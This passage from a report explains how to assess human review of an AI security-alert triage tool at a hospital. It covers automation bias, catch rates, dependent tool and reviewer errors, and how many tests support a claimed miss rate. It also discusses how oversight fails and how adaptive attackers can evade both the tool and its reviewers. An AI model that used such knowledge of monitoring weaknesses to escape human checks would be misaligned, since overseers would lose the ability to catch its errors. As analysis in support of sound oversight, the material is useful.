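Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Gaube and colleagues divide this into whether the information is available, whether the person notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. For the 3 a.m. sign-in, the employee's travel booking might be in a system the reviewer can't open or on a tab the reviewer never clicks, or the reviewer might read it and get the time zone wrong. Wider access would address the first problem, a better interface the second, and training the third.

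A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep, or a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander, can take it away. A reviewer eight hours into a night of near-identical alerts may fail this condition because of how the hospital designed the shift.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests. A reviewer paid by the number of alerts closed has a reason to focus on closing them instead. EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

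Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A reviewer who could not see the decisive log is therefore not to blame for the missed attack, although the review was still ineffective. Disciplining that reviewer would not give the next one access to the log.

An assessor can use the conditions to decide what to examine, but they don't set a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and control.

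### Automation bias

The best-known threat to these conditions is automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' standard definition, which describes the bias as letting a machine's output replace a careful search for evidence. It leads reviewers to make omission errors, such as closing the alert for a real attack because the tool didn't flag it as a concern, and commission errors, such as disconnecting a healthy server because the tool flagged it as compromised.

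Relying on a good tool is partly sensible, even though the name of the bias suggests a defect in the reviewer. If 99% of verdicts are right, a thorough check finds nothing wrong 99 times in 100, and the reviewer has other work to do. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because diverting attention to other tasks is then rational. Reviewers may therefore check a better tool less carefully, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

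People also err by trusting algorithms too little. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* discusses both automation bias and algorithm aversion, a preference for human predictions even over an algorithm shown to be more accurate, and concludes that no general estimate of overseers' reliability is available. A hospital therefore has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

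### Why the agreement rate is the wrong measure

Reviewers' rate of agreement with the tool is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose the tool gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer checks perfectly and overrides exactly those 100. A second overrides 100 verdicts at random, and can expect to correct one error and reverse 99 verdicts that were right. A third approves everything unread. The first two reviewers both agree with the tool 99% of the time, and the third agrees 100% of the time.

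| Reviewer | Overrides | Agreement with tool | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 99% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 100 | 99% | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one removes every error, while the other, who reviews at random, nearly doubles the number. The random reviewer leaves more errors than the reviewer who approves everything.

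Two other rates separate them. The catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects: 100% for the perfect reviewer and 1% for the random one. The false-override rate is the share of the tool's right verdicts that the reviewer wrongly reverses: 0% and 1%. If *e* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, then:

agreement = 1 − (*e* × catch rate) − ((1 − *e*) × false-override rate)

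When the tool's error rate *e* is 1%, a reviewer who catches every error agrees with the tool only one percentage point less often than one who catches none. A reviewer who overrides slightly more of the tool's correct verdicts would lower the agreement rate by as much.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that neither how often people agree with the AI nor how often they switch to its answer shows whether they were right to do so. Some studies therefore measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) separately.

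The joint accuracy of the person and the AI is also ambiguous. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) explains that it can rise because people get better at telling good advice from bad, or simply because they accept good advice more often. In the example, joint accuracy would rise from about 98% to 99% if the random reviewer approved everything instead.

A high agreement rate can sometimes show that review is failing, although no agreement rate can show that it works. If the tool's error rate is known, the agreement rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate, because every correction requires an override. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén was right 95% of the time, the officers could have corrected every error. If it was right only 80% of the time, they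 corrected at most a quarter of its errors.

This also makes it risky to require reviewers to disagree more often. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes official guidance that treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. In the example, a reviewer who had to override 5% of verdicts would have to reverse 500, at least 400 of which would have been right.

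Even the catch rate can mislead if it combines false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong verdicts were false alarms and 10 were missed attacks. A reviewer who corrected all the false alarms but none of the missed attacks would still have a catch rate of 90%. G3 therefore counts only wrong "benign" verdicts on attack alerts, and a safety case should report the two kinds of error separately.

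### Ability and readiness

A high catch rate can come from skill or from a habit of overriding the tool. A reviewer who decided every alert by coin toss would catch about half the tool's errors but also reverse about half its correct verdicts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating skill from the habit of overriding with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people decide whether a faint signal is present.

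Here the signal is an error by the tool. As the reviewer examines an alert, they gather evidence against the tool's verdict, and they override the verdict when that evidence passes a personal threshold. Wrong verdicts tend to produce more of this evidence, but correct ones produce some too, because plenty of innocent activity looks odd. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's evidence separates wrong verdicts from correct ones. Response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

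The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"). *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula, which for a reviewer becomes:

*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. The coin-tosser's two rates are equal, so *d′* is zero. The next example uses invented figures for a more realistic reviewer at the hospital.

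| Situation | Catch rate | False-override rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 2.3% | 2 |
| After a warning to be more suspicious | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| With better logs instead of a warning | 84% | 2.3% | 3 |

After the warning, the reviewer passes the 80% mark in G3 but is no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If six of the day's 600 verdicts are wrong, the warning leads the reviewer to correct about two more errors a day and to reverse about 80 more correct verdicts, most of which someone has to investigate. Better logs give the same catch rate without the extra work.

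A lower threshold may still be the right choice, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a needless investigation. But the assessor should know which change produced the improvement, because a threshold shifts with the rewards and penalties for each outcome and can easily move back. Sterz and colleagues mention, for example, that reviewers who have to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they couldn't justify reversing it. A new reporting requirement could therefore lower the catch rate even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

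*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with people using an automated aid to recognise targets, reports both measures because together they are more informative than percentage correct. The simple formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence from right and wrong verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width. This assumption may not suit alerts, because some attacks leave no trace in the records a reviewer sees. A safety case should therefore give the catch rate and false-override rate themselves, with *d′* as a supplement.

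### Hard cases

A reviewer has checked a verdict, rather than rubber-stamped it, if they would have overridden it had it been wrong. One correct decision can't show this. Suppose a reviewer glances at a "benign" verdict for three seconds and rightly agrees. An experienced analyst may recognise the hospital's nightly backup at once and would notice if it were running from the wrong machine. Sterz and colleagues accept split-second decisions as self-controlled, so speed alone doesn't disqualify the review. But if a real attack would have looked the same for those three seconds, the reviewer was only lucky. The way to measure the difference is the catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers override across many alerts. Logs of review times are at best indirect evidence.

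Slow, uniform reading isn't a reliable sign of checking either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as finding where the AI was weak and checking there.

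A reviewer who carefully reads every record on the screen still can't identify an attack if the log that would reveal it isn't among them. Extra training in reading those records won't help, but the reviewer could recognise that a log is missing and escalate the alert as undecided. To do that, the reviewer must know which logs should be there and be allowed to say that the evidence is insufficient.

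In another case, the reviewer sees that the tool is wrong but can't reopen the alert, perhaps because the tool has already closed it and only a supervisor can reverse a closure. The reviewer has epistemic access without causal power, and the attack continues. An experiment that only tested whether reviewers could judge a verdict's correctness would score this as a success. For G3 it has to count as a miss, since the catch rate counts corrected verdicts. Both the share of errors recognised and the share corrected are worth recording. If reviewers recognise 85% of errors and correct 40%, the hospital should fix its permissions before it pays for more training.

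Finally, the hospital might replace the reviewer with a second AI system. It could well have a higher catch rate than a tired analyst, and the same two rates would measure it. It still wouldn't be human review, because Sterz and colleagues require at least one "natural person" and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity, which technology may support. There are two reasons to keep this distinction, though it can seem arbitrary if the only aim is to reduce risk. A model can't carry the moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues include in effective oversight, and a test of the hospital's analysts doesn't show how well a model that replaced them would perform. The safety case can include the second system, but as a separate technical safeguard with its own tests.

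A mixed arrangement is more likely in practice, with the second AI picking the alerts that a person reads. The catch rate for the whole queue then has to count errors in the alerts that the AI did not pick, since no person reviews them.

### False reassurance

Some critics think that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they override an output, their own judgement is often worse. Second, because the policies assume that oversight works, they make it easier to adopt algorithms that nobody would trust without it. When something goes wrong, the human reviewer is blamed rather than those who chose the system.

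Green illustrates this with a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges use a risk-assessment algorithm in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court worried about the algorithm's errors and relied on judges to deal with them. Green replies that if the algorithm wasn't good enough to use on its own, there was little evidence that oversight made it good enough.

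The argument also applies to the hospital. A tool that misses 10% of attack alerts would probably not be acceptable by itself. The hospital assumes that reviewers catch 80% of those misses, calculates a joint miss rate of 2%, and buys the tool. If the reviewers actually catch only 10%, the joint miss rate is 9%. That is slightly better than having no reviewers, but without them the hospital would have judged the tool by its 10% miss rate and might not have bought it. EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes.

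Reviewers may also neglect the cases that matter most. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at AI tools in recruitment, employers said managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates. Alerts labelled benign are in a similar position to those candidates, and they include any attacks the tool missed.

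*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing language-model agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs, because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and, over time, lose practice at the task itself. If this is right, a reviewer who did well in a test last year may not do well now.

One could reply that this evidence counts against untested review but leaves open whether a particular group of reviewers, with particular logs and a particular workload, can catch a particular tool's errors. Green's proposal supports this reply. It would keep human oversight only where experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, had shown that people could do the job, and would require monitoring afterwards. Green also cites a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of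 its errors.

Testing of this kind is still far from routine. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes approaches ranging from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in its actual setting, and notes that the experiments require considerable expertise. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, is mostly a checklist. It calls for trained reviewers with manageable caseloads and a log of overrides with reasons. It also suggests, as an option, giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. A hospital could satisfy most of the list even if its reviewers missed almost all of the tool's errors.

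The reply seems right for triage tools, and it is stronger there than in the courts because a catch rate can be measured. Whether an alert came from an attack is a question of fact, even if investigators sometimes settle it late, while there is no comparable way to check whether a sentence was fair. But the reply also puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the reviewers. EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The equivalent in the hospital's safety case would be to assume a catch rate of zero until somebody has measured it, which leaves the joint miss rate at 10%, five times the limit in G1.

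## How tool and reviewer errors combine, and how many tests are enough

Suppose the hospital measures its reviewers' performance and finds that they overlook 20% of attack alerts, while the tool misses 10%. Multiplying these figures, as in the sketch of the safety case, gives a joint miss rate of 2%, which just meets the limit in G1. This calculation is valid only if the 20% was measured on attacks that the tool got wrong, as G4 requires, and reviewers never dismiss an attack that the tool correctly flagged. The second condition was an unstated assumption in the sketch.

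*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses the same problem in breast cancer screening. A computer marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. As in triage, real cases are rare (under 1% of the women screened have cancer), and a person makes the final decision. However, the X-ray tool only marks places worth examining, while a triage tool recommends an answer. Strigini and colleagues model missed cancers and leave false alarms for later work, so every probability in their models applies only to patients who have cancer. The hospital's equivalent of these patients is alerts from real attacks.

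### Two chances to notice an attack

Strigini and colleagues' first model, which they call "parallel detection", follows the procedure that the X-ray tool's designers intended. The reader studies the films alone, then looks at the computer's marks and examines anything new. A suspicious feature is therefore missed only if both the computer and the reader overlook it. The reader alone then judges whether a detected feature is cancer.

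A case can fail in two ways:

P(miss) = P(neither notices it) + P(at least one notices it, and the reader judges it harmless)

If all the failures were independent, three numbers would be enough. Write *m* for the probability that the tool overlooks the attack, *h* for the probability that the reviewer does, and *c* for the probability that the reviewer misjudges evidence that somebody has noticed. Then:

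P(miss) = *m* × *h* + *c* × (1 − *m* × *h*)

With *m* at 10%, *h* at 20% and *c* at 5%, the result is 6.9%. Attacks that nobody noticed account for 2 percentage points of this. The other 4.9 come from errors in the reviewer's judgement, which has no backup in this arrangement.

The trouble is the product *m* × *h*. Some attacks are harder to see than others, for software and people alike. If the tool has missed an attack, the attack is more likely to be a hard one, and so the reviewer is more likely to miss it too. This happens even if the tool and the reviewer never communicate. Strigini and colleagues add a term for it:

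P(neither notices it) = *m* × *h* + covariance

The covariance measures how much the tool's and the reviewer's failure probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero if a case's difficulty for the tool is unrelated to its difficulty for the reviewer. A made-up mix of easy and hard attacks shows how large it can be.

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Tool misses | Reviewers overlook | Both miss |
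|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Within each row, the tool and the reviewer fail independently, so the last column is the product of their miss rates. Over all attacks, the tool misses 10% and the reviewer misses 20%, so independent errors would lead both to miss 2%. They both miss 5%, and the 3-point difference is the covariance. The covariance can also be negative. If the tool caught every hard attack and missed 12.5% of the easy ones, it would still miss 10% overall, but both would miss only 1% of attacks. A tool that tends to miss different attacks from the reviewer can therefore be more useful to a team than a tool with a lower overall miss rate.

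In mammography at least, the covariance between tool and reader errors seems to be positive, meaning that both tend to miss the same cancers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a trial with 60 cancers. The tool marked 82% of the cancers that readers found easy and 27% of those they found difficult. They call this a weakness in a decision aid, which is most useful where people struggle. Only 15 of the cancers were difficult, but the gap is large enough to hold up despite the small sample. Whether security alerts follow the same pattern needs to be tested, but an attacker who imitates a system administrator's routine work probably makes detection harder for both tool and analyst.

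Strigini and colleagues had deeper doubts about the parallel model than covariance, which better data could resolve. The model needs separate values for *h* and *c*, but a reader may not notice a feature first and judge it second, and nobody knows how to observe where one step ends and the other begins. Readers might also judge a feature differently depending on whether they or the tool found it. A failure rate measured without the tool may not apply when the tool is used, since people may search less thoroughly if they expect help. Few triage tools require the intended procedure, and the reviewer usually sees the verdict on opening the alert, before reading any records.

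### What the reviewer does when the tool is right, and when it is wrong

The second model drops these assumptions. The tool goes first, the reviewer sees its output together with the evidence, and the reviewer's decision is the decision of the whole system. Strigini and colleagues call this sequential operation, and it needs only one equation:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

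The vertical bar means "given that". The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds however the tool affects the reviewer, because the two conditional probabilities already include any such effect. Somebody therefore has to measure those probabilities with the tool in use.

Suppose the tool misses 10% of attacks, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of the attacks the tool flags. Flagged attacks then contribute 5% of 90%, or 4.5 percentage points, to the joint miss rate. The rest depends on how the reviewer treats attacks the tool labelled benign.

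| Reviewer misses, of attacks labelled benign | Missed after a flag | Missed after a "benign" verdict | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 100% (automatic closure) | 4.5% | 10% | 14.5% |

With automatic closure, all of the tool's misses stand. A reviewer who misses 80% of them lowers the overall miss rate by only 2 percentage points, although the hospital pays for somebody to open every alert. Most of the benefit of human review comes from reducing the reviewer's miss rate from 80% to 20%.

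The top row also shows a gap in the hospital's safety case. G3 and G4 cover only the tool's wrong "benign" verdicts. If reviewers dismiss even 5% of correctly flagged attacks, the joint rate is 6.5%, more than three times the limit in G1. The case needs another goal for flagged attacks, which would be hard to meet. If the catch rate stays at 80%, the tool's misses use up the whole 2% limit, so reviewers could not dismiss any correctly flagged attacks.

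### A better tool or a more independent reviewer

Strigini and colleagues rearrange their equation to show what each kind of improvement can achieve. For one class of cases:

joint miss rate = P(human fails | machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × *t*

Here *t* is the reviewer's miss rate after a wrong verdict minus their miss rate after a right one. For a reviewer who misses 80% after a wrong verdict and 5% after a right one, *t* is 75 percentage points. For the reviewer who misses 20% after a wrong verdict and the same 5% after a right one, it is 15 points.

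Suppose the hospital's tool misses 10% of attacks, and its reviewers miss 80% of the attacks the tool misses and 5% of those it catches. The joint miss rate is then 12.5%. If the vendor halves the tool's miss rate to 5%, the joint rate falls to 8.75%. If the hospital instead keeps the old tool and cuts the reviewers' 80% to 20%, the joint rate falls to 6.5%. The vendor would have to cut the tool's miss rate to 2% to match that by improving the tool alone. Once the reviewers are at 20%, halving the tool's miss rate lowers the joint rate by less than one percentage point, because the reviewers' misses no longer depend much on the tool's.

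In this example, reviewers dismiss 5% of the attacks that the tool flags, so improving the tool alone cannot bring the joint rate below 5%. Reducing it further requires a change in the reviewers' work, such as more time for each flagged alert or a second opinion before anyone closes one.

These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way when the tool changes. If they relax because the tool has improved, the joint rate can rise. A tool that misses 5% instead of 10%, but leads reviewers to miss 80% of its errors instead of 20%, raises the joint rate from 6.5% to 8.75%. Strigini and colleagues thought this less likely in mammography, because the tool's misses were so rare that readers would hardly notice a change in their number. The same may be true of triage, where missed attacks mostly stay hidden. But reviewers would notice if a new version also raised fewer false alarms, and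 they could easily come to trust its "benign" verdicts more as well.

It also matters which attacks the tool gets better at. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for a screening clinic where 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult.

| Cancers | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool is right | Reader misses when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
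| Easy | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Tool and reader together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the tool ten times better on the easy cancers reduces this to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those when the tool fails as when it works. The same improvement on the difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer. A vendor who tunes a triage tool to raise its average recall will tend to work on the common kinds of attack, which may be the ones reviewers would have caught anyway.

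Strigini and colleagues point out that *t* can be large even when the tool has no influence on reviewers, so a large *t* does not prove that the tool misleads people. In the earlier table of easy and hard attacks, the tool and reviewers worked separately, yet reviewers overlooked half of the attacks that the tool missed (5 out of 10) and only about 17% of the ones it caught (15 out of 90). Differences in difficulty between the attacks caused the whole gap.

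The hospital needs to know which explanation applies, because the remedies differ. If reviewers err because they follow the tool, the hospital can hide the tool's verdict until they have judged the records themselves. If the attacks are hard to recognize, hiding the verdict won't help, and reviewers need other evidence, such as logs that the tool never searched. A fair test would give the same alerts to some analysts with the tool's verdict and to others without it. Povyakalo and colleagues had data of this kind, and their exploratory analysis suggests that both explanations can be true at once. Difficult cancers were hard for all readers, and the best readers did worse on them with the computer's help than without it.

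### How much credit engineers give a human check

Nuclear engineers have dealt with dependent errors since at least the 1980s, because plants rely on operators to check each other. The standard reference, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP gives analysts estimated error probabilities for tasks such as reading a gauge or operating a valve. Checking is one of these tasks, and the handbook's 1980 draft already included a table of probabilities that a checker fails to detect somebody else's error.

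THERP defines five levels of dependence between two successive human actions. Let *k* be the probability that the second action fails if it is independent of the first. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second action fails after the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists all five formulas. The table applies them to the hospital, with *k* = 5%, a tool that misses 10% of attacks, and reviewers who dismiss 5% of the attacks it flags. THERP is about people, so treating the tool as the first person is an analogy.

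| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer misses, of attacks labelled benign | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 5% | 5.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 9.75% | 5.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 52.5% | 9.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 14.5% |

The formulas limit how much a check can help. Even if *k* were zero, the second person would still fail 5% of the time at low dependence, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. Under high dependence, even a perfectly skilled checker can at most halve the errors, and under complete dependence the result is the same as automatic closure.

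Analysts choose the level from qualitative features, such as how closely the tasks are related in function and space, and how soon one follows the other. A reviewer who reads the tool's summary on the tool's own screen, seconds after it appears, is close on all three. "High" therefore looks like a sensible starting assumption, and it gives a catch rate of about 48%, well below the 80% in G3. "Low" is easier to justify for a reviewer who queries the raw logs first, in another system.

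The formulas are useful for discipline but much less useful for accuracy. Yang and Park report that the weights behind the levels (5%, 14% and 50%) had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated the weight for eight pairs of actions by student operators in a simulated reactor start-up, and got values from 20% to 100%, all above "moderate". However, each estimate is based on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the calculation takes its value of *k* from another method. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also object that THERP's levels don't consistently cover the range of dependence that probability theory allows. For instance, none of the formulas can give a result below *k*, so they can't represent a reviewer who is especially good at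 catching the attacks the tool misses.

In more recent guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst first identifies how one failure could lead to another and judges whether the two are independent, completely dependent or in between. Only the cases in between get a rough screening estimate or a detailed analysis of how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For a triage tool, the analyst would have to write down each link, such as the tool's summary omitting the failed search, which would give a reviewer a specific problem to fix.

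Chemical plants and refineries use a cruder rule. Their engineers often do a layer of protection analysis, which lists the separate safeguards against an accident and gives each a factor by which it reduces the risk. The factor for an operator who responds to an alarm is customarily limited to ten, so the analyst assumes that the operator fails at least one time in ten, however good the training records are. The analyst can use this factor only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure it reports, the operator has enough time, and the right action is clear in advance.

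If the hospital adopted the same limit, it could not claim a catch rate above 90%. The 80% in G3 is within that limit, but reviewers of "benign" verdicts have a harder job than the operator, who has an alarm to signal that something is wrong. They have to discover the error unprompted, while the screen shows no sign of a problem. The factor of ten therefore makes more sense as an upper limit for triage than as a default, and the hospital still has to justify any claim below that limit with measurements.

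### How many tests support a number

The number of tests needed depends on the claim they must support. Suppose a tool's true miss rate is *p* and engineers test it on *n* independent attacks. The probability that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the tool has a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attacks, so a clean result on 100 attacks is weak evidence that a tool's miss rate is below 1%. With 300 attacks, the chance falls to about 5%.

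By convention, engineers set this probability at 5% and solve for *p*. The solution is the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that the clean result doesn't rule out at that level:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. The exact requirements are close to it:

| Claim to support | Independent cases needed, with no failure |
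|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 2% | 149 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed alerts is an attack | about 30,000 |

A single miss raises the number of attacks needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The hospital has to choose the number in advance, because an engineer who keeps adding tests until the total looks good will eventually pass the tool by luck. Even a tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attacks without a miss. In practice, a vendor needs either a larger test or a tool far better than its claim.

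The reviewers' catch rate takes more test cases to establish, because it can only be measured on the tool's errors. If reviewers correct 45 of the tool's 50 wrong "benign" verdicts, they catch 90%, but a sample that small only just supports G3's claim of 80% at the 95% confidence level. A tool that misses 10% of attacks has to process about 500 attacks to produce those 50 errors.

In the last row of the table, analysts re-examine alerts that the tool closed and count how many turn out to be attacks. At five minutes each, 30,000 reviews take 2,500 hours. The result is also weak evidence about missed attacks, because the share of closures that are attacks can be tiny even when the miss rate is high. In the worked example at the start, only about one closure in 10,000 was an attack, yet the miss rate was 10%. At that base rate, a hospital that re-reviewed 30,000 closures and found no attacks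 would have shown only that the tool misses no more than about one attack in ten. To support a miss rate of 1%, it would need to review about 300,000 closures and find no attacks.

Even those totals are enough only if the second analyst recognises every attack. If the analyst recognises half, the hospital needs twice as many reviews to support the same claim.

### Adding what is already known

It seems wasteful to ignore what the hospital already knows about the tool before a test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates before the test, and then updates it with the results. The danger is that a complete prior requires a probability for every possible miss rate, and few people hold such detailed beliefs.

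*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) recommends conservative Bayesian inference as a way round this. The assessor states only a part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.2%". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them leads to after the test.

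The worst case is easy to find here. Say the hospital wants to claim a miss rate of at most *p*, and the assessor has prior confidence *θ* that it is no higher than some smaller value *ε*. The least favourable prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where a clean test is least likely among the good values. It puts the rest just above *p*, where the tool breaks the claim but has the best chance of passing anyway. After *n* attacks without a miss:

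confidence in the claim = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

For a claim of 1% and a value of 0.2% for *ε*, the number of clean tests needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.2% | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 366 |
| 80% | 194 |
| 90% | 93 |

An assessor with strong earlier evidence needs only a third of the 299 tests that the rule of three requires, while one who starts with even odds that the tool is good needs more than 299. The numbers differ because the rule of three limits how often a bad tool would pass the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular tool is good. That probability also depends on how likely the tool was to be bad before testing. Assessors sometimes deal with this by using a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to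 100% as equally likely and requires 298 tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that such priors add unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

The prior evidence also has to support a stricter limit on the miss rate than the one claimed. If the claimed limit is 1% and the assessor can only say "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%", then *ε* equals *p*, the two terms cancel, and confidence stays at 80% after any number of clean tests. In the worst case, the tool's miss rate is either exactly at the limit or just above it, and no realistic test could tell these apart.

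Zhao and colleagues expect the prior to come from the model's training data, its design, and formal proofs that small changes to an input don't change the answer. This approach suits developers, and it works better for small networks than for large ones. A hospital that buys a triage agent built on somebody else's language model sees little of this evidence. It may have results from another hospital or an earlier version, and both are reasonable grounds for some prior confidence, but the 80% or 90% is still a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby's general suspicion of numerical confidence applies to it. A certifier can at least recalculate with a lower figure and see whether the conclusion holds.

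### Correlated alerts, drift and attackers who adapt

The rule of three and the usual form of conservative Bayesian inference both assume that the tests are independent trials with a constant probability of failure, an assumption that alerts mostly don't meet.

One intrusion can produce dozens of alerts. If 300 alerts come from 30 intrusions and the tool tends to get all the alerts from one intrusion right or all of them wrong, the hospital has closer to 30 tests than 300, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%. Zhao and colleagues note a common belief that dependence between successive cases has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but add that this needs more study. The belief seems doubtful for alerts that share an attacker, an account and a set of logs, so counting intrusions is the cautious choice. Decisions by the same reviewer are also correlated, so the hospital can learn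 a good deal about three analysts from 300 of their decisions but little about analysts who join later.

A constant probability of failure also requires, in Zhao and colleagues' words, "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". The hospital receives 600 alerts a day, and one in a thousand is an attack alert, so 300 attack alerts take about 500 days to arrive. The vendor will surely update the tool in that time, and on a strict reading each update resets the count to zero. This is the main reason to test on recorded attacks, which engineers can replay in an afternoon. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to changing failure rates and new operating conditions, but the extensions need assumptions about how large the change could be.

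The mix of cases can change too, even if the tool and the staff stay the same. Engineers call the expected mix the operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) include it in their estimate of a classifier's reliability, arguing that reliability depends on how people will use the software. In the table of easy and hard attacks, 20% of attacks were hard, and 5% of all attacks got past both the tool and the reviewer. If half of the attacks were hard, 12% would get past both.

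Attackers who adapt can shift the profile further. If they used only hard attacks, the tool and reviewer would both miss 24% of them, even though every measurement behind the original 5% would still be correct. A larger sample of past attacks doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the old average more precise.

Supporting a separate limit for each kind of attack, as suggested earlier for G2, takes far more tests. Suppose the 300 test attacks were 30 each of ten kinds, and the tool caught them all. The upper bound on the average miss rate is 1%, but for any single kind it is 10%. Supporting 1% for every kind would take about 3,000 attacks. Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests that hunt for as many errors as possible. At the hospital, the team that builds the countercase would do the hunting. If they get through on 6 of 20 attempts, those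 6 show which kinds of attack need their own tests. The 30% isn't an estimate of the miss rate, because the team was looking for weak points.

A certifier should therefore ask for the upper bound for each kind of attack as well as the average, and for a list of the known kinds that nobody has tested, where the upper bound is 100%.

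## Tests on recorded attacks

With recorded attacks, the hospital can test the tool without waiting more than a year for enough live ones. Engineers also know the right verdict on each alert, because somebody staged the attack. However, the recordings usually come from another network, so an assessor needs to know how the test works before relying heavily on the score.

### Building a test from old logs

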